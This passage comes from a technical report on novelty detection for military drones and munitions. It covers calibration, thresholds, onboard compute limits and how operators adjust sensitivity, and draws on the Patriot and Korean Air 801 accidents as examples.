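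The researchers fixed the false alarm rate at 1%, using separate recordings without targets. In one simulation with irregular sea clutter and receiver noise, the autoencoder matched a robust conventional detector for most target speeds, even when its signals were 2 to 3 decibels weaker, or roughly half the power. On real recordings from the South African coast, the autoencoder did worse than the conventional detector on targets with no apparent motion towards or away from the radar, which are the hardest to separate from the sea.

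The researchers improved detection with two changes. They normalised each signal using the statistics of the sea at neighbouring ranges, which reduced the effect of local conditions. They also converted each detector's score to the probability that sea alone would produce a score at least that high, then combined the logarithms of the two probabilities. In one recording, the combination reached a miss rate of 20% with signals 1 to 2 decibels weaker (about 20% to 37% less power) than the conventional detector needed. In the other, the signals could be 0.5 to 1 decibel weaker.

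These gains are useful, but a 1% false alarm rate is high for a radar that checks many combinations of range and speed at once. A radar checking 96 ranges and 16 speeds would produce about 15 false alarms in every scan.

### Why more data may not be enough

A novelty detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone, and for some problems no amount of them is enough to find the best detector. Suppose each input is a single number and familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. OOD inputs are spread evenly over either the lower or the upper half of that range, and the developer can't tell which from the familiar inputs. If they are in the lower half, the best detector flags everything below 0.5. It misses no OOD inputs but wrongly flags 50% of familiar ones, so its miss rate and false alarm rate average 25%. If they are in the upper half, the best detector flags everything above 0.5 and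 has the same error rates.

The training data are the same in both cases, so the developer has to choose one detector for both. Say it flags a share *a* of the lower half and a share *b* of the upper half. Its false alarm rate is (a + b)/2, and its miss rate is 1 − a in the first case and 1 − b in the second. Averaged over the two cases, the error is

½ × [(a + b)/2 + 1 − (a + b)/2] = ½

whatever the values of *a* and *b*. No detector can beat a coin toss on average, although someone who knew where the OOD inputs were could get the error down to 25%.

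OOD detection is not learnable, in the technical sense, when OOD inputs can fall among familiar ones in places the developer can't predict. This means that no method, however much training data it has, can get as close as desired to the best possible error in every case the problem allows.

The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* does not avoid this difficulty. It requires OOD data to lie where familiar data have almost no probability, but it applies to each input together with its correct label, and a detector receives only the input. An unlisted tank has a label that never occurs in training, so it meets the definition even if its radar image could be mistaken for a T-72's.

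If the familiar and unfamiliar images themselves don't overlap, a perfect detector exists, and it flags everything outside the familiar region. The developer still has to find the edge of that region from a limited number of images. A rule strict enough to flag every vehicle that differs from the training images would also flag a repainted T-72. The developer can't tell from familiar images alone which differences matter and has to decide, for instance by choosing features or example outliers.

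Detectors that rely on a classifier's features also can't detect differences that those features ignore, which is why dogs were mistaken for cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

This limit may also explain the swapped radar result. In the easier split, the network had to tell a BTR-60 from the similar BTR-70, which would have required fine detail. In the harder split, most of the known types were less alike, so the network could have used coarser features that didn't separate personnel carriers from everything else. Lee and Kim did not test this explanation.

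### Replies from larger models and cleaner tests

A network trained on millions of varied images may have features that the drone's classifier lacks, and developers can compute a novelty score from those features instead. EVA02-L-448, a large image model, had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on other OOD datasets, the best result of any model in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, but 65.0% on that benchmark's own images. Each figure is either the false alarm rate at a 5% miss rate or the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Broad training seems to help a great deal with many kinds of unfamiliar image, but much less with those that most resemble familiar ones.

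Faulty test data also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 popular OOD datasets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the apparent errors came from the data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* gives the example of a photograph that appears both in ImageNet and in a collection used as OOD data.

The assumption behind the learnability argument, that unfamiliar inputs could turn up anywhere, is too pessimistic for much civilian traffic. A developer can predict that a drone will encounter buses, tractors and fire engines, and can use images of them as training outliers.

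### How far public tests apply to combat

A test with many vehicles of unlisted types makes a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be where such vehicles are rare. In the first row of the radar table, 48% of the test images showed withheld types, and 87% of the images that Lee and Kim's method flagged did show such types. If only 1% of the vehicles a drone meets were of unlisted types, about 7% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

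MSTAR also contains too few kinds of vehicle to show that a detector meets the munition's 5% miss-rate requirement. Lee and Kim withheld at most seven at a time. Even if a detector had caught all seven, and they were a random sample of what a drone might meet, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than about 35% of vehicle types.

Lee and Kim describe the MSTAR images as meticulously crafted, and say that near-perfect recognition on such images has not carried over to real applications. A battlefield adds burnt-out vehicles, camouflage nets, smoke, jamming and decoys, often several at once. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests unfamiliar objects and altered familiar ones, but not combinations such as an unfamiliar vehicle half hidden by smoke and seen through a damaged lens. Testing whether a platform responds to a flag in time requires trials on moving vehicles, such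 as those in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, rather than stored images.

All these tests count misses as though each came from a separate, accidental encounter. But an opponent who finds one decoy that the detector accepts can build hundreds of them, so a miss rate of 5% across many kinds of vehicle could rise to nearly 100% across the objects the opponent actually deploys.

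## Fitting the check into the platform's computer, power and time

A detector that does well in a published test may still be too slow or too large for a drone, or use too much power. Researchers usually test detectors on desktop machines with large graphics cards. On a platform, the detector shares a small computer with the classifier and the navigation software, and it has to flag an input while the platform can still turn away.

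### The limits a platform sets

A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. If the classifier needs 20 milliseconds, a detector that runs after it has 13 milliseconds before the next frame arrives.

Running the check uses power, which shortens flight time. Suppose a small drone uses 150 watts to fly and 15 watts for computing, and can stay up for 40 minutes. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) measured a total of about 5.2 watts on a Jetson Nano, an older NVIDIA board, while it ran object detection. Adding such a board to run the out-of-distribution detector would shorten the flight by just over a minute, ignoring the board's weight.

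Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and a processor that gets too hot slows itself down. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), which measured cucumbers with a depth camera, a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan kept its full speed through 30 minutes of continuous work. Keeping a processor cool would be harder in a sealed pod in desert sun. A lower power setting can also waste energy. In the same experiments, a Jetson Orin Nano used 73% more energy per cucumber at its 7-watt setting than at its 15-watt setting, probably because the job took longer and the board drew its background power throughout.

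Weapon makers seldom publish which processors they use, but NVIDIA's Jetson boards, sold for robots and other autonomous machines, show what is available. NVIDIA rates the Jetson Orin Nano Super, which has 8 GB of memory, at 67 trillion operations a second. The much larger Jetson Thor has 128 GB and is rated at 2,070 trillion, and its power can be set between 40 and 130 watts. The Thor rating is for operations on 4-bit numbers when the chip can skip many zeros, so a detector that uses 16-bit numbers would gain far less from the larger board than the ratings suggest.

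### What each kind of detector costs

The table assumes a classifier that produces 512 features per vehicle, with each number stored in 32 bits (four bytes).

| Detector | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy score | Almost none | A few operations per class |
| Training with outliers | None | None on board |
| Mahalanobis distance, one shared covariance matrix | About 1 MB | About 260,000 multiplications per vehicle |
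| Nearest neighbour, one million stored images | About 2 GB | About 512 million multiplications per vehicle |
| Autoencoder | A second network | One run of that network, or several |
| Vision-language model | A second, usually large network | One run of that network |
| Ensemble of five | Four more copies of the classifier | Five times the classifier's own, in total |

An image classifier typically performs billions of multiplications per image, so the Mahalanobis score adds well under a thousandth to the work.

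The nearest-neighbour score mainly uses memory capacity and bandwidth. Its 2 GB of features would fill a quarter of the Orin Nano Super's memory. A datasheet from the distributor Muwon Korea lists Thor's memory bandwidth as 273 GB a second, so reading all the features once would take at least 7.5 milliseconds. Keeping one stored image in ten would cut the features to 0.2 GB and the reading time to less than a millisecond. The developer should then reduce k by the same factor, say from 50 to 5, because each group of similar images would also be a tenth of its original size.

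Comparing raw images is much slower. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reports that comparing each camera frame pixel by pixel with 8,160 training images took about 2.1 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The simulated car in the test took a new frame every 0.05 seconds.

They also tried two faster detectors. The model these were meant to protect needed 3.9 milliseconds to estimate the distance to an obstacle. One detector, a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point, took about 2.4 milliseconds. The other, an autoencoder that rebuilt each image several times to make its score steadier, took 15 milliseconds with 5 versions, 31 with 10 and 65 with 20. With 20 versions, it couldn't keep up with the car's camera even on a desktop. They concluded that both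 detectors take about as long as the model, which is fair only for the first.

### Measurements on small boards

Several teams have timed detectors on hardware that a small robot could carry. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) describes a detector for unusual motion between frames. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) covers unusual brightness, and *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) covers rain and unfamiliar backgrounds. All three teams used the compressing half of an autoencoder and scored the short code it produced.

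| Detector | Hardware | Time per check | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, 32-bit | Raspberry Pi 3B+ | 149 ms | 8.7 MB |
| Motion, 8-bit | Raspberry Pi 3B+ with Google's Edge TPU accelerator | 58 ms | 2.4 MB |
| Brightness, 8-bit | Jetson Nano | 56 ms | 17.8 MB |
| Rain and background, full size | Jetson Nano, main processor only | 132 ms | 12.4 MB |
| Rain and background, half the neurons removed | Jetson Nano, main processor only | 54 ms | 4.4 MB |

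None of these would keep up with a camera at 30 frames a second, though the boards are old by now.

An accelerator doesn't always make a detector faster. Feng and colleagues also moved a detector that rebuilds the whole image onto the Edge TPU, and its running time rose from 347 to 492 milliseconds. Most of the rebuilding couldn't run on the accelerator, so the data had to travel back to the Raspberry Pi over a slow USB link.

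Fitting the motion detector onto the Raspberry Pi also made it less reliable. The original version used seven successive frames and took about half a second to run on the Pi, so the researchers cut the input to two frames. In a test with artificial rain and a miss rate of 5%, the share of flags that were genuine fell from 74% to 55%.

Newer boards are much faster, but the gain depends on the software. On the Orin Nano Super, *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed a fruit detector at 29 milliseconds in ordinary 32-bit form. Compiling it with NVIDIA's TensorRT software reduced this to 12 milliseconds, and using 16-bit numbers reduced it further to 6.2. At that speed, an ensemble of five such detectors would take 31 of the 33 milliseconds between frames. Going down to 8 bits made the detector barely any faster. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board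 Data Reduction* (2026), the same step cut the time by about 13% on a Jetson AGX Orin, a board between the Orin Nano and Thor.

Some runs can also take much longer than the average. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) recorded times from about 80 to 250 milliseconds for one model on the main processor of an Orin Nano. A developer with a hard deadline should plan for the slowest run, measured with all the platform's other software running.

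### Delay measured in metres

Collecting ten frames at 30 frames a second takes 0.33 seconds, during which a missile flying at 250 metres a second travels 83 metres. A detector that needs 58 milliseconds per frame can score only 17 frames a second, so scoring ten would take 0.58 seconds, during which the missile would travel 146 metres.

The loitering munition, diving at 50 metres a second, had 16 seconds to check a vehicle and break off. At 250 metres a second, it would have 3.2 seconds. An operator who needs 12 seconds to answer couldn't do so in time, so the faster weapon would have to break off automatically.

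Developers accept some delay because several frames together give more reliable evidence than one. The detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos raised at most two false alarms in 108 simulated drives under familiar conditions. On average they took 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, to flag rain heavier than in training. A car at 97 kilometres an hour covers 16 to 32 metres in that time. Part of the delay arose because the rain in the test grew heavier gradually and was barely unusual at first.

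A published AUROC may depend on a delay that is too long for a weapon. The method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) scores images in batches of 200, half of them OOD, and a camera at 30 frames a second needs 6.7 seconds to fill a batch. With photographs of places as the OOD inputs, the method reached an AUROC of 0.96 in batches, but only 0.76 when it scored images one at a time after a warm-up on 200.

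### Compression moves the scores

Developers often shrink a network to fit the board. Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, pruning removes the weights that matter least, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one. All three methods change the logits and features, and therefore the novelty scores.

When Bansal and colleagues pruned their motion detector, the average scores of familiar and OOD images rose together, and the AUROC held up. When about 90% of the weights were removed, both groups' scores and the AUROC fell sharply. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also reports that pruning moved the energy-based scores of both groups in the same direction.

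A shift like this can leave the AUROC intact and still ruin the threshold. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 10 and OOD images 16, both in bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If compression moves every score by 2 and the developer keeps the old threshold, the results are:

| Version | AUROC | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
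|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 5% | 9% |
| All scores 2 higher | 0.98 | 26% | 1% |
| All scores 2 lower | 0.98 | 0.4% | 36% |

Compression can also make familiar and OOD inputs harder to tell apart, and changing the detection threshold won't fix this. When Rahiminasab and colleagues removed half the neurons, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to about 0.86 for rain and from 0.88 to about 0.80 for backgrounds. For rain, this means the detector wrongly ranked about 14% of pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, up from 3%, although they describe the performance as preserved.

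*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models. Quantising improved OOD detection in many of them but tended to reduce accuracy on altered versions of known objects, so a drone that must recognise tanks in snow would lose more than it gained. Without retraining, quantising generally left the models with an outdated logit scale (the number that multiplies the similarities before softmax), so their confidence percentages no longer meant what they had before. Quantising the part of the model that reads text did the most damage, but a drone with a fixed list of class names can avoid this by storing the text features before the flight.

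Quantising can make a detector less accurate, and one likely cause is the way the range of values is set. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and developers usually spread them over the range seen in familiar data, as Feng and colleagues did. An unfamiliar image may produce a value outside that range, which the conversion will clip to the nearest end. This could remove the extreme values that would have revealed the image as unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues' detectors lost some accuracy when quantised, more than classifiers usually do.

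*CucumberVision at the Edge* reports that an object detector stopped working when all of it was converted to 8 bits, but worked when its final part was left in higher precision. Developers may also want to keep the layers that feed the novelty score in higher precision.

The developer therefore has to set the threshold on the compressed model, running on the actual board, using familiar images kept out of training. For distance scores, the stored features, class means and covariance matrix must also come from the compressed network. Bansal and colleagues recommend preparing a 16-bit version for the graphics processor and an 8-bit version for the main processor. A platform that switches between them needs a separate threshold for each.

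### Sharing the classifier's hardware or adding a second board

The detectors that need the least processing reuse features the classifier has already computed, so they fail too if the classifier's program crashes or its memory becomes corrupted.

Running a separate detector on the same board avoids some of this dependence, but the detector then competes with other software for resources. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a small robot that ran a novelty detector, an object detector and lane-following software on one Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, the novelty detector triggered an emergency stop within 800 milliseconds, and the lane-following software still met its deadlines. But the object detector slowed drastically, probably because the processor was almost fully loaded and the memory was full. A missile flying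 at 250 metres a second would travel up to 200 metres before such a novelty detector responded.

Some chips, such as the AGX Orin, have a fixed-function engine beside the graphics processor. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026), a road-sign detector ran fastest and used the least energy on that engine, with almost unchanged accuracy. A novelty detector could run there while the classifier uses the graphics processor, though the two would still share memory, cooling and a power supply.

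A second board with its own power supply would keep working if the main computer failed, but it adds weight and needs its own copy of the camera images. It protects only against hardware and software faults. A copy of the same network will give the fire engine the same wrong score, and two boards fed by one camera receive the same blurred image. For an independent judgement, the second board needs a differently trained network or, better, another sensor.

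On a small drone, the extra power for a second network may be hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to compute the novelty score from the classifier's features and add a tiny separate processor that checks height, speed and location. The same processor can check that a fresh novelty score arrives on time and treat a late or missing score as a flag. On a larger vehicle with power to spare, developers can give the detector its own network, board and sensor.

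## Setting the sensitivity for each mission

Developers can set the threshold from familiar inputs alone, which determines the false alarm rate but doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake would be. They can also weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss, which fits the threshold to the mission but requires numbers that nobody knows well.

### A threshold from familiar examples

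Conformal calibration converts a novelty score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of familiar inputs that the developer kept out of training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration inputs. A low p-value means that few familiar inputs look as strange as the new one.

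Suppose a developer has 999 calibration images of listed vehicles. If 49 of them score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 50/1,000, or 5%. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector should flag an image when its p-value is 1% or less, meaning that at most nine calibration images score at least as high. The developer can sort the 999 scores, take the 990th smallest as the threshold and flag anything above it. If the new image shows a listed vehicle, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten places lead to a flag.

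With n calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 50 images that is about 2%, so a detector with a 1% threshold would never flag anything.

Calibration sets the false alarm rate for any novelty score, even a useless one. A detector that gave every image a random number would also flag 1% of familiar images, but it would miss 99% of fire engines. Calibration doesn't control the miss rate, which depends on how well the score separates fire engines from tanks.

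The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this average may not satisfy someone who has to rely on a single set, because an unlucky set can give too many false alarms for as long as it is used. With 999 independent images, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Using the 994th smallest score as the threshold would give about 93% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1%, but the detector would miss more out-of-distribution inputs. Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that covers every threshold at once, which is useful if the threshold will change between missions.

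### Why a new theatre breaks the calibration

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new familiar input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Moving to a new theatre breaks this assumption. Suppose the calibration images came from a desert and the drone now flies over forest. If familiar scores follow a bell curve and the forest background raises them all by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If the background instead lowers the scores of both tanks and fire engines, there will be fewer false alarms but more misses.

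Video also breaks the assumption, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means 18 false flags a minute, and they would tend to come in bursts. Calibrating on tracks makes more sense, with one score for each vehicle the drone follows, such as its average score over a fixed number of frames.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new environment. Suppose 100 of the 999 images show forest and the whole mission is over forest. The desert images get a weight of zero, and the p-value depends only on the 100 forest images. The lowest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 1%, so the detector flags only images that score above every forest image. If the calibration set contains no forest images, weighting cannot help.

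A new calibration set collected in the theatre is better, for example one filmed on flights over captured or allied vehicles of the listed types. Using whatever the drone films on its first few flights is easier, but some of those images may show unlisted vehicles. If 20 of the 999 images show fire engines, and these score higher than all the listed vehicles, the 990th smallest score will belong to a fire engine. The detector will then miss about half of the fire engines the drone films later.

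### Weighing false alarms against misses

Calibration can deliver a false alarm rate of 1% or 20%, and the mission determines which is better. The usual way to decide is to compare expected costs. If the classifier is always right about familiar inputs, the cheapest policy is to flag an input x when

p_O(x) / p_I(x) > (1 − π) · C_FA / (π · C_miss)

Here p_O(x) is the probability density of x among OOD inputs, and p_I(x) is its density among familiar ones. The likelihood ratio, p_O(x)/p_I(x), measures how much more typical x is of OOD inputs than of familiar ones. π is the share of all inputs that are OOD, C_FA is the harm from flagging a familiar input, and C_miss is the extra harm from leaving an OOD input unflagged.

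The rule follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. Flagging x is a mistake only if x is familiar, so its expected loss is proportional to (1 − π) · p_I(x) · C_FA. Leaving x unflagged is a mistake only if x is OOD, so its expected loss is proportional to π · p_O(x) · C_miss. Flagging x has the lower expected loss when the second product is larger.

If π is 1% and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The detector should flag an image only if it is more than 99 times as typical of OOD inputs as of familiar ones. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 0.99.

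Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general rule that also counts the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. Suppose mislabelling a listed vehicle is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the classifier has a 5% chance of mislabelling an image. The expected harm from that mistake is half the harm of a false alarm (0.05 × 10 = 0.5), so the rule halves the cut-off for the likelihood ratio. The best check therefore combines a novelty score with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. In an artificial example, the check had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The classifier's error rate on the familiar inputs it accepted was 15.7% with the likelihood ratio alone and 13.3% with the best combination.

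### Three missions

Detectors produce scores, so the developer has to convert the cut-off into a threshold on the score. Suppose the scores for familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a score of *s* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of *e*^(2*s* − 2). The table applies the simpler rule to this detector on three platforms, with invented costs and values of π.

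| Platform | π | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Armed drone near civilians | 5% | 100 times | 0.19 | 43% | 3% |
| Ship's last-ditch missile defence | 10% | One-twentieth | 180 | 0.02% | 94% |

On the surveillance drone, a false alarm takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, and a miss puts a wrong label in a report that other people will check. Unlisted vehicles are so rare that the setting that minimizes the combined harm from false alarms and misses fails to catch more than half of them. Catching 90% of them would mean flagging 24% of the listed vehicles.

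On the armed drone, a false alarm lets a real tank escape for the moment, while a missed detection could lead the drone to kill a fire crew. There is also more civilian traffic, so π is higher. The rule allows a false alarm rate of 43%, which may be too high for the drone to do its job. If so, the programme needs a better detector, because raising the threshold would let fewer targets escape but lead to more civilian deaths.

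On the ship, a false alarm from the check would stop the defence from firing at a real missile seconds before impact. The setting that minimises the expected harm from mistakes leaves the check almost switched off, and it reduces that harm by less than 3% compared with having no check.

Even that small benefit depends on unfamiliar objects being harmless. An unfamiliar object might be a new type of missile, in which case holding fire would be the worst response. Franc and colleagues assume that answering on an OOD input costs more than withholding the answer. If enough of the unfamiliar objects are new missiles, that assumption fails, and a flag should not stop the ship from firing. The flag could still prompt the crew to investigate an object while it is further away.

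Readiness to fire also carries risks. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

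The Patriot criteria show the danger of using one setting everywhere, although they weren't a novelty check. Near an airbase, many of the objects descending towards a battery are friendly aircraft. A novelty check there would need a higher π, and so a lower cut-off, than one on a ship alone at sea.

### Estimating the costs and π

Franc and colleagues say the costs are difficult to define because they are often in different physical units. For the armed drone, someone has to decide how many escaped tanks are as bad as one dead firefighter. Commanders and their lawyers are better placed to make that moral and legal judgement than the engineer who sets the threshold.

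Nobody has a reliable count of the unlisted vehicles in enemy territory, and their share can change within hours as civilians flee. Errors in π have a large effect on the threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 10 when π is 0.1%, about 1 when π is 1%, and 0.09 when π is 10%. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain because it depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. A sensible approach is therefore to calculate the threshold for several plausible values and choose one that gives tolerable results across the range.

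Franc and colleagues also describe an approach that needs neither π nor the costs of false alarms and misses. The user limits the share of familiar inputs the check may reject and the share of OOD inputs it may accept, then minimises the classifier's errors on the familiar inputs that remain. The loitering munition's requirements, a false alarm rate below 10% and a miss rate below 5%, are limits of this kind. The detector in the table can't meet both, because at a miss rate of 5% it flags 36% of familiar vehicles. If the scores for familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, meeting both limits requires an AUROC of about 0.98.

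Limits like these are easier to test and to explain to a commander than a cost ratio. But setting them still requires a judgement about costs, because choosing 5% instead of 1% means deciding how many misses are acceptable.

### Adding up evidence over time

A conformal martingale combines the p-values of successive inputs into a running total. The total starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by some factor. One standard factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 1%, exactly 1 for 25%, and 0.5 for 100%. If the inputs are familiar, all p-values are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the total will ever reach 100 to 1%, however long the mission lasts. Here the first two inputs are ordinary and the next four are odd:

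| Input | p-value | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1% | 5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1% | 5 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 1% | 5 | 78 |
| 6 | 4% | 2.5 | 195 |

A threshold of 100 would produce a flag at the sixth input. A per-input check set to 1% would flag the third, but it would also flag one familiar input in every hundred for as long as the drone flew. With 999 calibration images, one image can multiply this total by at most about 16, so no single image could take it from 1 to 100. The method suits rain that has set in, or a vehicle that the drone can view from several angles, but it would miss a fire engine that the drone sees only once.

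The delay grows during a long uneventful flight. Familiar inputs produce many small losses and a few large gains, so the total typically shrinks by about 18% per input. After 300 familiar inputs, it would take about 39 successive p-values of 1% for the total to reach 100, compared with three at the start. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the uneventful period. The paper's alternative starts a new total at every input and combines all the totals, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation, this cut the typical delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came late.

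Bhattacharyya and Ramdas distinguish two ways to limit false alarms. The first limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. The second allows false alarms eventually but sets a minimum for the average number of inputs before one, called the average run length. A developer might choose the first for a munition that makes one flight and the second for a surveillance drone that flies for months. A high average doesn't rule out early false alarms, but their version also limits the chance of one in the first m inputs to m divided by the guaranteed run length. With a guaranteed run length of 10,000 inputs, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 is at most 5%.

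For a long run length, their method's delay is roughly the logarithm of the run length divided by a measure of how much the inputs have changed. If scores follow a bell curve and rise by 1.2 standard deviations, that measure is 0.72, and the delay is about 13 inputs for a run length of 10,000 and 19 for a million. Waiting for six more inputs therefore makes false alarms 100 times rarer, provided the change persists.

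These guarantees also depend on exchangeability, which fails badly when the inputs are successive frames of one vehicle. The factor 0.5/√p exceeds 1 whenever the p-value is below 25%. If every frame of a tank gave the same p-value, the total would eventually reach 100 for a quarter of all familiar tanks, instead of the promised 1%. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found a similar effect when they monitored the errors of simulated forecasts that each covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. Although nothing had changed, the martingale crossed its threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with two or three when the forecasts had independent data. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simplest case. A drone could likewise use one p-value for each new viewing angle, though collecting them would take longer.

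Cai and Koutsoukos used their detectors to monitor camera frames from a simulated car, and acknowledged that the frames were not exchangeable. For one detector, they computed the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames and chose the window's length after studying how strongly neighbouring scores were related. This method loses the formal guarantee, so testers have to measure the false alarm rate on realistic drives or flights.

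If the calibration set is fixed, an unlucky one biases every p-value in the same direction, and the errors multiply. The method can also miss a drastic change in the inputs if the p-values stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, as *Conformal Blindness* (2026) demonstrates. The running total then behaves as it would without the change, and waiting longer doesn't help.

### Who may change the setting

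Some classifiers learn during training when to abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) lists several that need the penalty for abstaining to be set in advance and must be retrained if it changes. A threshold on a separate novelty score is a single number that someone can change in seconds. This makes it practical to adjust the check's sensitivity for each mission, but also easy to lower it for the wrong reasons.

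Attempts to reduce false alarms can weaken a safeguard. In August 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam in bad weather. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Guam had a system to warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but it wasn't working properly. FlightGlobal reports that a change meant to reduce false alarms had introduced a software error, and that investigators thought a working system could have helped to prevent the crash. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, mainly blamed the flight crew but listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. Staff had reportedly meant the restriction to be temporary, and no document recorded their agreement.

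Someone operating an armed drone under pressure could make the same mistake. If the operator switched the detector to the surveillance drone's setting in the table, the false alarm rate would fall from 43% to 1.6%, and the improvement would be obvious within minutes. The miss rate would rise from 3% to 56%, but the operator would learn of a miss only after a strike, if at all. Seeing false alarms but not misses during a mission encourages operators to turn the detector down even when its setting is right.

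Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that giving users control helps only if they have the relevant information and can adjust the settings correctly. An operator who has seen a few dozen vehicles can't estimate a π of 1%. But using one fixed setting for every mission would repeat the Patriot's problem, and crews who can't adjust an unsuitable detector may look for a way to switch it off.

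As a reasonable compromise, the programme office could test a few settings and the commander could choose one before launch. On the armed drone, the operator could raise the sensitivity freely but would need the commander's approval to lower it. If a flag looks wrong, the operator could examine the image and approve that one target, which leaves the check in place for the next vehicle. The system should record who made each change and why, and restore the commander's setting after the mission.

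Conditions can change during a flight, for example when a drone leaves open desert and enters a town. The commander can plan for this by drawing a boundary on the map and having the drone switch to a more sensitive setting, also tested, when it crosses the boundary. The switch then doesn't depend on a radio link or a decision made under fire. If the drone loses satellite navigation, it should use the most sensitive setting it carries.

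Letting the detector adjust itself to recent inputs is riskier. Han and colleagues found that a forecasting model that kept updating itself adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer showed the change, while the errors of an unmodified copy stayed high. A detector that recalibrated on its latest 999 inputs would similarly come to accept fire engines after enough had passed, and an opponent could exploit this by repeatedly showing it decoys. If developers want automatic adjustment, the platform should also run the original detector at its original threshold, and the self-adjusting version should not be able to cancel the original's flags.

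## Alerting an operator without flooding them

Even at a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, one drone's video can produce 18 false flags a minute, and no operator could examine them all while also running the drone.

Alerting the operator once per vehicle instead of once per frame keeps the number of alerts manageable. Suppose the drone follows 200 vehicles an hour, each as a single track, and 1% of them are unlisted types such as fire engines. A detector with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags on average 1.8 of the two unlisted vehicles and 9.9 of the 198 listed ones. The operator gets about 12 alerts an hour, of which about 15% are for unlisted vehicles.

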